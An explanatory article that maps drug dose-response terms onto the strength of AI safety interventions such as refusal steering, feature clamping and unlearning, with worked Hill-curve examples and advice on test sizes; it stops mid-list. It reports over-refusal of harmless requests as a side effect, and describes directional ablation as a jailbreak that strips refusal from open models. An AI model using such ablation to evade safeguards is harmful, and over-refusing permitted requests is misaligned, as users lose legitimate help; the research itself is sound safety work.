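# Therapeutic windows for AI safety interventions: safety effect against capability damage as strength grows

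## What is a therapeutic window, and what does it mean for an AI model?

A therapeutic window is the range of doses at which a drug does enough good without doing too much harm. A lower dose does not work, and a higher one causes side effects worse than patients or doctors will accept. Some safety researchers who work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have borrowed the idea. Several of their techniques for changing a model's behaviour have an adjustable strength, like a dose. As the strength rises, the intended change usually grows, and so does unintended damage to the model's other abilities.

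In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) made Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model, refuse more dangerous requests, but this also damaged its capabilities. They found a component of its internal activity that goes with refusing and held it at a high fixed level while the model answered. Without the intervention, Phi-3 Mini refused 58% of the unsafe prompts in WildGuard, a test set that includes dangerous requests with a cover story. It refused 91% with the component held at 10 and 96% at 12. Its score on a set of school word problems in mathematics fell from 82.5% to 70% at 10 and 36% at 12. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its answers to the capability tests, so refusals don't explain the drop. The share of WildGuard's harmless prompts it refused also rose, from 6% to 41% at 10 and 68% at 12.

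Raising the setting from 10 to 12 increased refusal by five points and lowered mathematics performance by 34. O'Brien and colleagues still suggest 12 for uses where safety comes first, and 10 where a user wants a balance. Which setting is right, if either is, depends on how much refusal the user needs and how much mathematics performance the user can give up. Pharmacologists have worked on this kind of problem for about a century and have names for its parts.

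### Dose and response in pharmacology

A dose-response curve plots the dose along the bottom and the response up the side. A graded curve gives the size of the response in one subject, or the average over several: how far blood pressure falls, for example. A quantal curve gives the share of subjects who show a yes-or-no response, such as falling asleep. Both tend to be S-shaped, and pharmacologists often fit them with the Hill equation:

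E(d) = E_max · dⁿ / (ED50ⁿ + dⁿ)

Here d is the dose, E is the effect above the baseline, E_max is the ceiling that the effect approaches, and n sets how steep the curve is. When d equals ED50, the effect is half of E_max. On a quantal curve, ED50 is the dose at which half the subjects respond. EC50 is the same quantity with a concentration in place of a dose.

TD50 is the dose that produces a chosen toxic effect in half the subjects, and LD50 is the dose that kills half of them. The British pharmacologist J. W. Trevan introduced LD50 in 1927, with a procedure that used 40 or more animals. The halfway point is easier to measure than the extremes and needs fewer subjects. But it doesn't describe the most sensitive animals, some of which die at doses far below the LD50.

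Early toxicologists divided LD50 by ED50 and called the result the therapeutic index. Most drugs cause serious harm at doses well below the lethal one, so the index is now usually TD50 divided by ED50, also called the protective index. A higher index means a wider gap between the effective dose and the toxic dose. The published index is about 100 for the sedative diazepam and about 2 for the heart drug digoxin. Doctors who prescribe drugs with a low index, such as digoxin and lithium, measure the level in the patient's blood and adjust the dose.

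A single ratio can mislead, though, because it depends on which harm is counted and hides how steep the curves are. One published index for the opioid remifentanil is 33,000, yet anaesthetists treat it as a narrow-window drug because it slows breathing at doses far below the lethal one. Now suppose two drugs each have an ED50 of 10 mg and a TD50 of 100 mg, and so an index of 10. If n is 4 for both curves of one drug, a 30 mg dose helps 99% of patients and harms fewer than 1%. If n is 1 for both curves of the other, the same dose helps 75% and harms 23%. Toxicologists therefore sometimes use a different ratio, the dose that kills 1% divided by the dose that works in 99%.

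Potency is also separate from efficacy. Merck Manuals' *Dose-Response Relationships* compares three drugs. Drugs X and Z reach the same maximum response, but X reaches it at a lower dose, so X is more potent but not more effective. Drug Y is more potent than Z but has a lower maximum response. Similarly, an intervention on a model is not better just because it takes effect at a low strength.

*LORDs* (2025), a paper on the design of dose-finding trials, defines the therapeutic window as the range of doses from the minimum effective dose to the maximum tolerated dose. Both depend on thresholds that the trial's designers choose. The minimum effective dose can be higher than the maximum tolerated dose, in which case the window is empty.

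### What the interventions change inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, and researchers widely suppose that concepts correspond to directions in that space.

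**Steering** changes a model's activations while it runs. If h is the activation of a token at some layer, steering replaces it with h + αv, where v is the chosen direction and α sets the strength. One common way to find v is to compare two sets of prompts. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a refusal direction by averaging a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and subtracting the average over 128 harmless ones. When they added this direction to the activations, models refused even harmless requests; one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that users mostly choose α by trial and error, and that too small a value leaves the behaviour unchanged while too large a value degrades performance.

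O'Brien and colleagues found their direction with a sparse autoencoder. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) explains that this is a second neural network that learns to compress and rebuild the model's activations while keeping most of its own units at zero. Each unit stands for one direction, or feature, which often matches a recognisable concept. The autoencoder for Phi-3 Mini had 24,576 features, of which 32 were active at a time. Clamping a feature fixes its value whatever the prompt. If the feature would naturally have the value z and the user clamps it to c, the activation moves by (c − z) times the feature's direction. Clamping is therefore a form of steering in which the push varies from token to token.

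**Directional ablation** removes the part of a model's activation h that lies along a chosen direction. For a direction r of length one, it replaces h with h − (h·r)r. The product h·r measures how far the activation extends along r, and the subtraction brings that to zero without changing anything at right angles to r. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token, and 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters largely stopped refusing harmful requests. They present the method as a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, so efficacy here means less refusal. Complete removal is a single dose, but a user can get a range of doses by multiplying the subtracted part by a number between 0 and 1, or above 1.

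**Unlearning** changes the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay fixed while the model runs. The term first meant removing the influence of particular training data without retraining the whole model, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) traces how it came to cover dangerous knowledge too. Researchers usually can't guarantee removal in large models, so they test whether the knowledge still appears in the model's output. They train the model further on a forget set, which contains text on what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains text meant to protect the rest of its knowledge. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, the forget set consists of papers and documents on biosecurity and cybersecurity, and the retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A widely used method,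 RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), pushes the activations on forget-set text towards a random direction and holds the activations on retain-set text in place. The dose is the number of training steps, or how much emphasis the training puts on forgetting.

To measure benefit and harm, researchers mostly use ready-made tests:

- **WMDP** tests hazardous knowledge. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. After unlearning, a low score is the aim.
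- **MMLU** is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across school, university and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.
- **GSM8K** is the set of school word problems from the Phi-3 Mini experiment. The model has to work through several steps and produce a number.
- **WildGuard** and **XSTest** contain both unsafe prompts and safe ones. Some of XSTest's safe prompts merely sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a computer program). **HarmBench** contains harmful requests.

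MMLU and GSM8K often stand in for capability as a whole, which is a good deal to ask of two tests.

### The drug terms on a language model

| In a drug trial | On a language model |
|---|---|
| Dose | Strength: a steering coefficient, a clamp value, a number of unlearning steps |
| Patient | A prompt, a training seed or a whole model |
| Benefit | Efficacy: the change the user wants |
| Toxicity | Off-target damage: lost capability, refusal of harmless requests, weaker safety elsewhere |
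| Death | Collapse: repetitive, empty or meaningless output |
| Minimum effective dose | The lowest strength that meets the efficacy floor |
| Maximum tolerated dose | The highest strength that stays within the damage limit |
| Therapeutic window | The usable window: every strength that meets both |

The Phi-3 Mini figures can be used to locate the two midpoints roughly. The model refused 58% of unsafe prompts before the intervention, so the safety effect is the rise above that. If 96% is the ceiling, half the possible gain comes at 77%, which the model passed somewhere below a clamp value of 10. It lost half of its mathematics score somewhere between 10 and 12. ED50 is therefore below 10 and TD50 above it, so the therapeutic index is greater than 1. An index above 1 doesn't guarantee acceptable damage, because TD50 here is the point at which the model has lost half its mathematics score.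 A user who would give up no more than five points on GSM8K could accept neither 10 nor 12. An efficacy floor and a damage limit, both fixed before the test, are more useful to that user than the index.

In most steering experiments, the prompt corresponds to the patient in the table. Each prompt either gets a refusal or does not, and the share refused at each steering strength gives a quantal curve. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) reports such curves, using about 200 prompts for each setting. Answer length, which varies by degree, gives a graded curve. A random seed can also be the patient, because two unlearning runs that differ only in their seed produce slightly different models.

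A whole model can also be the patient, and the safe strength can differ greatly between models. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) reports an attempt to steer two sizes of the same coding model towards a chosen programming language. A strength counted as safe if every target prompt produced code in that language and no control prompt did. For Rust, a strength of 8 was safe for the smaller model, but no strength was safe for the larger one. For C#, no strength was safe for the smaller model, but a strength of 2 was safe for the larger one. A curve measured on one model may therefore not apply to another, even if it was drawn from thousands of prompts.

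### A borrowed vocabulary without a standard

AI researchers adopted the language of pharmacology gradually. In a 2024 study of 29 features, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a "sweet spot" for steering. By 2026, papers were using pharmacological terms explicitly. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) has "dose-response" in its subtitle, and Pinto used EC50 to compare the same steering in chat and in agents that use tools. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) marks a "behavioral flip point", a "sweet spot" and a "collapse point" on each dose-response curve.

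*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) uses the term "therapeutic window". Yap steered a Qwen model that was acting as an agent. One of his steering directions concerned deference, the tendency to ask the user before acting. When he applied the steering only while the model processed the prompt, a strength of 1 had a weak effect, and a strength of 2 clearly increased the number of actions the model took without asking. At a strength of 3, the model made no tool calls in 84% of scenarios, compared with 38% without steering. Yap interprets this as a loss of coherence. He calls the window narrow, but the experiment used only three strengths and 50 scenarios, so it can place the window's edges only somewhere between 1 and 3.

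Other writers use their own terms. A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, plots the intended effect against lost coding ability and calls the gap between the curves the "viable steering window". *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) uses "control window" for the range between the point where behaviour flips and the point where output collapses. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) refers to a "behavior–capability frontier" and a capability-loss budget.

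The limits behind these names also differ. Yap counts output as collapsed when more than 80% of scenarios contain no tool call. *How Far Can You Steer?* requires that the loss on protected benchmarks stay within a set budget, even on a pessimistic reading of the statistics. In one experiment in *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), a strength qualifies if the model keeps at least 80% of its unsteered capability score. Phi-3 Mini at a clamp value of 10 kept about 85% of its score on both GSM8K and MMLU, so it would pass that 80% test but fail a budget of five points. Whether a window exists can therefore depend on the limit each group of researchers chooses.

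### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Steering strength has no unit that is comparable across models, whereas doctors can measure a drug in milligrams and allow for body size by prescribing milligrams per kilogram. Bhandari and Wade measured the typical length of the activation vector at the layer they steered in four models of similar size, and found 9.4 in Llama-3.1-8B, 10.4 in Mistral-7B, 267 in Qwen2.5-7B and 403 in Gemma-2-9B. A push of length 10 is therefore slightly larger than the whole activation in Llama but about 2.5% of it in Gemma. Pinto's highest doses ranged from 13 in one model to 4,096 in another. Unlearning has the same problem. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, the tuning setting λ ranges from 0.01 for some methods to 11 for another.

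The closest equivalent to milligrams per kilogram is a dose measured relative to the model's own scale. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026), for example, sets the strength as a fraction of the model's typical scale at the steered layer. This helps, but equal relative doses can still have different effects, because directions differ as well as models. Yap's direction for eagerness to use tools, at 12.8 times the typical size of the activations, left the model making tool calls in 74% of scenarios. His deference direction, applied to every token at 10.2 times that size, stopped tool calls altogether. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) finds no consensus on what scale to use or on what a given magnitude means. A therapeutic index is somewhat easier to compare than a raw dose, because dividing one strength by another cancels the unit.

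The other difference is how an intervention ends. A drug takes time to leave the body. Steering stops when the user stops adding the vector, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Unlearning changes the weights, so every later user of that copy gets the same dose, and the only sure way to undo it is to load an older copy. Directional ablation can be done at run time or in the weights. Arditi and colleagues show that removing r from each weight matrix that writes to the activations has exactly the same effect on the output as removing it at run time. The two versions would have the same window, but an operator who sees damage can immediately switch off only the run-time version.

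Even steering can have lasting effects within a conversation. The model caches its computations on earlier tokens and reuses them, and the project page *Improving Activation Steering* describes how steered entries in that cache degrade coherence over successive turns. Words already generated under steering can also prolong its effect. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, steering only the last token of a prompt led the model to begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse with no further intervention. These effects don't carry over to a new conversation, which starts with an empty cache.

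## How is a window curve built and read?

A window curve consists of two curves, one for effect and one for damage, drawn over the same range of strengths. Building and reading it takes five steps:

1. Choose a measure of the intended effect and one or more measures of damage.
2. Fix the efficacy floor, and a damage limit for each damage measure.
3. Apply the intervention at a series of strengths, from zero upwards, and take every measurement at each one.
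4. Plot effect and damage against strength, on one horizontal axis.
5. Read off the strengths that pass every test.

If E(s) is the effect at strength s and D(s) is the damage, the usable window is the set

W = {s : E(s) ≥ floor and D(s) ≤ limit}

When safety effect and capability damage both rise steadily with strength, the window is one unbroken range of strengths. With several damage measures, the window ends at the strength where the intervention first exceeds any of their limits.

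A window can be empty because damage reaches its limit before the effect reaches the floor, or because the effect never reaches the floor. *Leverage Is Not Reach*, which steers single neurons, separately records neurons that do not change behaviour at any dose that leaves the output coherent. Reducing the damage would not help someone steering one of these neurons.

### Measures and thresholds

A damage measure is useful only if the intervention can affect it. Bhandari and Wade steered only the last token at each step of generation. A model answers an MMLU question in a single step, so it was steered once, whereas it was steered at every new token when writing a GSM8K solution. MMLU accuracy stayed flat across the whole range of strengths, but fell from 80% to 36% when they steered every token. They made GSM8K their main test, then found that their scoring program couldn't read some correct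 answers. Fixing the program changed the marks of 1,644 answers, and one run that had seemed to lose too much capability turned out to be acceptable.

Collapsed outputs also need to be counted. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study of which sparse-autoencoder features can steer refusal, leaves them out of its effect score. Bhandari and Wade also leave them out when they measure answer length, but report the failure rate beside it. Without the failure rate, a strength that turns 90% of outputs into gibberish could still look effective based on the other 10%.

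Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, carried out the whole procedure on a small scale. They studied whether models' choices respond to steering along a pleasant–unpleasant direction, and looked for the strongest dose at which each of seven models still wrote coherent text. They measured damage with an automatic screen that flags passages with fewer than four words, heavy repetition or very few distinct words, and accepted a dose if the screen flagged no more than 25% of passages. To measure the effect, they fed the steered text back through the unsteered model and checked whether that model's activations had shifted in the intended direction, with a t-statistic of at least 2. The chosen doses ranged from 0.15 times the typical activation size in Gemma-3-27B to 0.70 times in Mistral-Small-24B.

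Those thresholds would be weak for a safety intervention. A t-statistic of 2 indicates that a shift is probably not due to chance, but with enough text even a tiny shift would pass. The screen also doesn't test whether a fluent passage is correct. When a model passed the coherence test but never the effect test, Berg and Kaiser used the strongest coherent dose anyway, although under a strict reading that dose was outside the window.

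Researchers need to set the thresholds before the sweep because, once they have seen the curves, they can nearly always choose a floor and a limit that leave a gap between them.

### A worked example

Suppose that both curves follow the Hill equation, with an ED50 of 4 and a TD50 of 12:

E(s) = sʰ / (sʰ + 4ʰ)

D(s) = sʰ / (sʰ + 12ʰ)

The therapeutic index is 3 for any value of h, which sets the steepness. The user requires at least 90% of the full effect and accepts at most 5% damage.

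| Strength | Effect, h = 4 | Damage, h = 4 | Effect, h = 8 | Damage, h = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 1.2% | 50% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 71% | 2.9% | 86% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 84% | 5.9% | 96% | 0.4% |
| 7 | 90% | 10.4% | 99% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 94% | 16.5% | 99.6% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 98% | 32.5% | 99.9% | 18.9% |

The effect reaches 90% when (s/4)ʰ = 9, so the lower edge of the window is 4 × 9^(1/h). Damage reaches 5% when (s/12)ʰ = 1/19, so the upper edge is 12 / 19^(1/h). With h = 4, the effect reaches 90% at a strength of 6.93, but damage exceeds 5% above 5.75, so there is no window. With h = 8, the window runs from 5.26 to 8.30.

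Whether a given index leaves a window therefore depends on how steep the curves are. For these two thresholds, and curves of equal steepness h, a window exists only if the index is at least 171^(1/h), where 171 is 9 × 19. This minimum is 3.62 when h is 4 and 1.90 when h is 8. When h is 1, it is 171, which is higher than diazepam's index.

Whether a window exists depends on the thresholds as well as the slopes. If the user with h = 4 lowers the floor from 90% to 80%, a narrow window opens between strengths 5.66 and 5.75. If the user instead keeps the floor at 90% and raises the damage limit to 10%, only a strength of 6.93 qualifies.

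UC Davis' *Therapeutic Index* calls the toxicologists' 1%-to-99% ratio the margin of safety and calculates it from toxic rather than lethal doses. Here the ratio is 0.30 when h is 4 and 0.95 when h is 8. It does change with the slopes, but its thresholds are fixed at 1% and 99%. When h is 8, the user who asked for 90% and 5% has a comfortable window, even though a ratio below 1 suggests that there is no safe dose.

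### How many test items

Each point on a real curve comes from a limited number of questions, so it has sampling error. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). With 200 questions and 80% accuracy, the interval is about ±5.5 points. That is too wide to certify a 5-point damage limit, because even if the steered model scores the same as before, the interval includes a loss of more than five points.

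The unsteered score also has error, but both versions of the model answer the same questions, so the researcher can compare them question by question. Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 questions right, and steering turns ten right answers wrong and two wrong answers right, for a loss of four percentage points. If the researcher treats the two scores as unrelated, the interval on that loss is about ±8 points. The paired comparison that Miller recommends narrows it to about ±3.4, so the true loss is probably between 0.6 and 7.4 points. This strength may therefore exceed the limit even though the measured loss is within it.

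Miller also calculates how many questions a test needs. Detecting a 3-point difference four times out of five takes about 969 questions, under assumptions he considers reasonable. With 198 questions and one sampled answer to each, the smallest difference a researcher could reliably detect is 13.2 points; sampling ten answers to each question lowers that to 7.5. Uncertainty is greater when questions are related. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. A two-point gap is often within the noise even with a few thousand questions, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons.

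Bhandari and Wade tested whether compressing a model changes how much accuracy it loses when steered. They used 200 GSM8K problems per measurement and called two versions equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lay within a three-point margin. They calculated that a single model had almost no chance of meeting this standard, and all six single-model comparisons were inconclusive. They could show equivalence for only one of the two compression methods, and only by pooling three models, which gave an interval from −2.6 to +0.7 points. A damage limit should work the same way, so an intervention strength should pass only if the whole interval lies within the limit. "No significant loss" is a much weaker finding, because a small enough test will produce it for almost any intervention.

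The usual formula also fails near 0% and 100%, where many damage measures start. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets everything right or everything wrong, the formula gives an interval of zero width. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For a score of 80% on 200 questions, the Wilson interval is only slightly different, at 73.9% to 85.0% instead of 74.5% to 85.5%. But if a steered model refuses none of 50 harmless prompts, the usual formula gives a refusal rate of 0% with no margin of error, while the Wilson interval extends to 7.1%. To show by the Wilson interval that the rate is at most 5%, a researcher would need at least 73 harmless prompts with no refusals.

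### How finely to space the strengths

A sweep measures only the strengths on its grid, so it can miss a window that falls between two of them. *Look Before You Steer* tests each feature at 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 to find the strength at which refusals rise by ten points. If a feature never reaches that threshold, the paper records the required strength as above 20. This spacing suits a search over a wide range, but it would find no window in the worked example with h = 8, where a strength of 5 gives only 86% of the effect and the next strength, 10, does 19% damage. The upper edge of that window is 1.58 times the lower edge, so a grid in which each strength is 1.5 times the last would be sure to land inside it, while one that doubles each time might not.

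Testing only widely spaced strengths can also obscure where a model's output suddenly fails. Bhandari and Wade steered four models towards shorter answers and achieved maximum reductions of 12% to 30%, depending on the model, before the output abruptly became empty. Qwen2.5-7B had almost no failures at strengths up to 40 in either direction and failed from 60, so its limit could be anywhere between 40 and 60. Mistral-7B's output was clean only from −4 to +4, a margin of about one grid step.

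Linear interpolation between two measured points is risky near such a drop. Bhandari and Wade used it to estimate the capability loss for a chosen change in answer length. The estimated loss averaged 8 points where fewer than 5% of outputs failed at the neighbouring strengths. Where at least 30% failed at one of them, it averaged 53 points, mostly because of the collapse at that strength.

A fitted curve can go wrong in the same way. When Pinto measured OLMo-2-7B as an agent, the effect rose to 0.995 of its maximum at a dose of 30, then dropped to about zero at 43 as the output became incoherent. The fitting program drew a falling S-curve through the points and placed the midpoint at 37, beyond the collapse. This made the agent appear to need a dose 20 units higher than the same model in chat. Reading the halfway point directly from the data gave a dose 3.6 units lower. Pinto excluded this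 case and now fits a curve only to grids with at least five doses, a fourfold dose range and a midpoint inside that range. Only one of the 25 grids from his earlier work qualifies.

The curves also do not always rise steadily. Yap found that moderate steering towards tool use made his agent worse, while stronger steering moved it into a different, stable way of behaving. The set W can therefore have a gap, and a sweep that stops at the first failure would miss the usable strengths above it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) recommends a coherence check at every strength to distinguish a real switch in behaviour from a breakdown.

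*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds the edge of the window by binary search instead of testing a fixed grid of strengths. It sets a target level of coherence and starts with strengths from 0 to 10. It then tests the midpoint, keeps the upper half of the range if coherence is still above the target and the lower half if not, and repeats. About ten tests locate the edge to within 0.01, but only if coherence falls steadily as strength grows, because each step discards half of the remaining range untested.

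*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) chooses the layer and the range of strengths together. It gives each layer its own grid of strengths, then looks for the layer and range that change style the most within separate limits on unreadable outputs and repetition. Choosing the layer first, by its average performance over many topics, can favour a layer whose best results each need a different range.

### Correcting for guesses, and scores in one number

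Researchers correct scores on four-option tests such as MMLU for guessing, which gets 25% of answers right on average. The corrected score is (score − 0.25) / 0.75, which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. This correction can change the verdict on an intervention. For example, a model that falls from 60% to 48% on MMLU keeps 80% of its raw score but only 66% of its corrected score. GSM8K doesn't need the correction because a model has almost no chance of guessing the right number.

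The correction widens the error bars by a third, so ±5.5 points becomes ±7.4. It also hides how a model fails, because researchers usually set negative values to zero, which gives a model that guesses the same corrected score as one that produces nothing readable.

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* goes one step further and combines benefit and harm in one number, S-Unlearning:

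S-Unlearning = corrected forgetting × corrected utility

Corrected utility is the score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, corrected for chance. Corrected forgetting is highest when accuracy on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, is no better than guessing. The product of the two ranges from 0 to 1 and is zero whenever MMLU accuracy falls to chance, so a method can't score well by badly damaging the model.

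However, this score should be compared with the model's score before unlearning. The paper's four models score between 0.27 and 0.30 before any unlearning, because they already get many WMDP questions wrong. Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.30 both before and after RMU. Two of the unlearned models score 0.00. Forgetting can be zero only if a model answers every WMDP question correctly, so those two must have lost practically all of their measured general knowledge.

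A model's starting ability also caps its score. A model with 65% on MMLU that forgot everything hazardous and lost nothing else would reach only 0.53. And because the score is a product, it doesn't show whether forgetting or utility is weak. Forgetting of 0.9 with utility of 0.5 gives 0.45, and so does forgetting of 0.5 with utility of 0.9. A user with a floor for safety effect and a limit on capability damage might accept one of those models and reject the other.

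### Plotting effect directly against damage

Many papers leave out the strength axis and plot effect against damage, with one point for each strength. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested two unlearning methods this way. One trains the model to make the target text less likely, and its strength is the number of training steps. The other trains a copy of the model to memorise the target text, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model, and its strength is that multiple. Steps and multiples can't be compared directly, but plotting retained knowledge against target knowledge puts both methods on the same axes. The better method is the one whose curve lies closer to the corner with full retention and complete forgetting.

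Wu and colleagues divide the scores by their starting values and summarise each curve by the area under it. An area of 0.5 means that target knowledge and other knowledge decline at the same rate. The area averages over the whole curve, including parts where the model has lost far more capability than any user would accept, so a method can have a better area than another but perform worse where the capability loss is acceptable.

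A user can still tell from such a plot whether a window exists, by drawing the floor and the limit as two lines and checking whether the curve enters the acceptable corner. The plot doesn't show at what strength the window starts or how wide it is. When both Hill curves have the same steepness h, the shape of the plot depends only on the index raised to the power h. An intervention with an index of 3 and h = 8 therefore traces the same curve as one with an index of 9 and h = 4, since 3⁸ and 9⁴ are both 6,561. If both have an ED50 of 4, the first has a window from 5.26 to 8.30 and the second from 6.93 to 17.24. A user who aims for the geometric midpoint of the window can overshoot by 26% with the first before damage passes the limit, and by 58% with the second. Printing the strength beside each point would show where the window lies and how wide it is.

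## Why does damage grow with strength?

The damage has two main explanations. The first, overdose, is that a push that is large compared with the model's normal activations puts the later layers into states that rarely or never occurred in training, whatever the direction of the push. The second, entanglement, is that the direction that carries the target behaviour also serves unrelated skills, so changing the behaviour changes those skills too. The theory of overdose is more developed, and most of it is about steering.

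### Why a small dose can be nearly free

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau work out how steering affects a language model simple enough to solve exactly. Each word in the model's vocabulary belongs to exactly one concept, and each context (the text so far) uses words from a single concept. A word is more likely to follow a context from its own concept than one from another. The model stores one vector per context and converts it directly into next-word probabilities, without a stack of layers. It has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real texts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely match a fixed list of words.

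The steering vector v is again a difference of averages, here between contexts with the target concept and contexts without it. Adding αv to a context's vector changes the probability of each next word z from p(z) to

p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

M(z) is the word's log-odds, meaning its average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. It is positive for words that belong to the target concept and zero or negative for all others. The sum over the whole vocabulary keeps the total probability at 1.

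For example, a model might be steered towards joy in a context where "joyful" and "glad" each start at 2% probability. The last column gives the rise in cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the words that actually come next.

| Strength α | "Joyful" (M = 2) | "Glad" (M = 1) | All other words (M = 0) | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 96% | 0 |
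| 1 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 82.6% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 49.6% | 6.7% | 43.6% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 85.6% | 4.3% | 10.2% | 2.06 |
| 4 | 96.7% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 3.88 |

The combined probability of the two joyful words rises from 4% to 98% along an S-shaped curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the target concept's total probability is always ½[1 + tanh((r + ν(α))/2)], where r depends on the starting probability and ν(α) starts at zero and increases with α. Most single words, such as "glad", instead peak and then fall, because the word with the highest log-odds takes over, which makes the output repetitive. Words outside the concept peak at lower strengths than words inside it, so there can be a range of strengths where the concept is prominent and the model still has a variety of words to choose from. The peaks move with the context, so no single strength is best for every prompt. By the same theorem, most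 other concepts fall towards zero probability, although the paper's commentary describes them as returning to their unsteered level.

For small α, the added loss is approximately

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ α² · Var(M)

Here Var(M) is the variance of the log-odds over the words the model would normally predict, averaged over contexts. The formula has no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero. The concept's probability is not at a minimum at zero strength, so it rises roughly in proportion to α. Halving a small strength therefore halves the effect but cuts the damage to a quarter. In the example, a strength of 0.1 raises the probability of joyful words from 4.0% to 4.6% and adds 0.0005 to the loss. A strength of 1 produces about 20 times the increase in probability and almost 180 times the increase in loss.

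A dose that does almost no damage may still be too weak to reach the efficacy floor. The result also covers only the average loss on training text. A model's score in school mathematics, or how often it answers harmless requests, need not be at a peak when the strength α is zero, so either could fall in direct proportion to α.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on eleven models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, using 12 concepts that included joy, evil and coding. In every model, the loss on a million tokens of web text followed the predicted U-shape around zero. Most of the concept curves were S-shaped, but steering the early layers gave erratic results. The model that judged whether a concept was present also made mistakes. It counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, which made one curve rise too early. Its instructions accepted any related word, even in a sentence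 that made no sense, so an output that only repeated "joyful" would count as a complete success.

### What happens at large strength

The simple model leaves out layer normalisation, a step in real language models that rescales the activation to a standard length before each part of a layer uses it. If α is very large, h + αv points almost exactly along v, and after rescaling almost nothing of h remains. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the next-word scores then approach those that v alone would give, so the model makes the same prediction whatever the prompt. At a strength of 200, the most likely next words for models steered towards joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". At such strengths the loss stops growing, whereas in the simple model's table it would keep growing by almost 2 for each extra unit of strength. In a real model, the damage curve starts flat, steepens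 and then levels off, much like the toxicity curve of a drug.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured a similar curve in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They gave each model pairs of valid answers, one showing a trait and the other its opposite. They used the total probability of the two answers to measure the model's "utility" and the balance between them to measure its "preference". Utility was highest near zero strength, stayed at that level over a narrow range, then declined and levelled off. The same happened when they scaled up a trained change to the weights, so the pattern isn't limited to steering vectors.

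One explanation is that normal activations lie on or near a thin, curved region of the space, called the activation manifold, and that later layers work reliably only there. Steering moves the activation in a straight line, which leaves this region once the steering is strong enough. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) supports this explanation. Steering along the curve kept the model close to its normal range of outputs, while straight-line steering passed through regions far from that range and gave less natural outputs.

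Xu and colleagues fitted a formula based on this idea, and it accounts for more than 95% of the variation in most of their curves. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the utility formula has up to eight adjustable constants, and many other formulas with that many constants would also fit a smooth hump. Xu and colleagues also assume that the steering direction has almost no component along the direction that carries utility, which would be false if the two were entangled.

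### The control-window law

In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Hongliang Liu uses the overdose idea to calculate whether a window exists for a single neuron. The neuron's output adds some multiple of a fixed vector v to the activation r, and the intervention adds an extra dose t, which gives r + tv. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the budget B = ‖r‖/‖v‖, where the bars stand for length. At a dose of B, the push is as long as the activation itself.
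2. Divide the dose by the budget to get the relative dose, g = t/B.
3. Convert g into an alignment, the cosine of the angle between the steered activation and v. The vector v is usually almost at right angles to r, so r and tv form two sides of a right triangle and the alignment is g/√(1 + g²).
4. Compare two alignments: the trigger, where the behaviour changes, and the ceiling, where the output collapses. Coherent control exists only if the trigger is below the ceiling.

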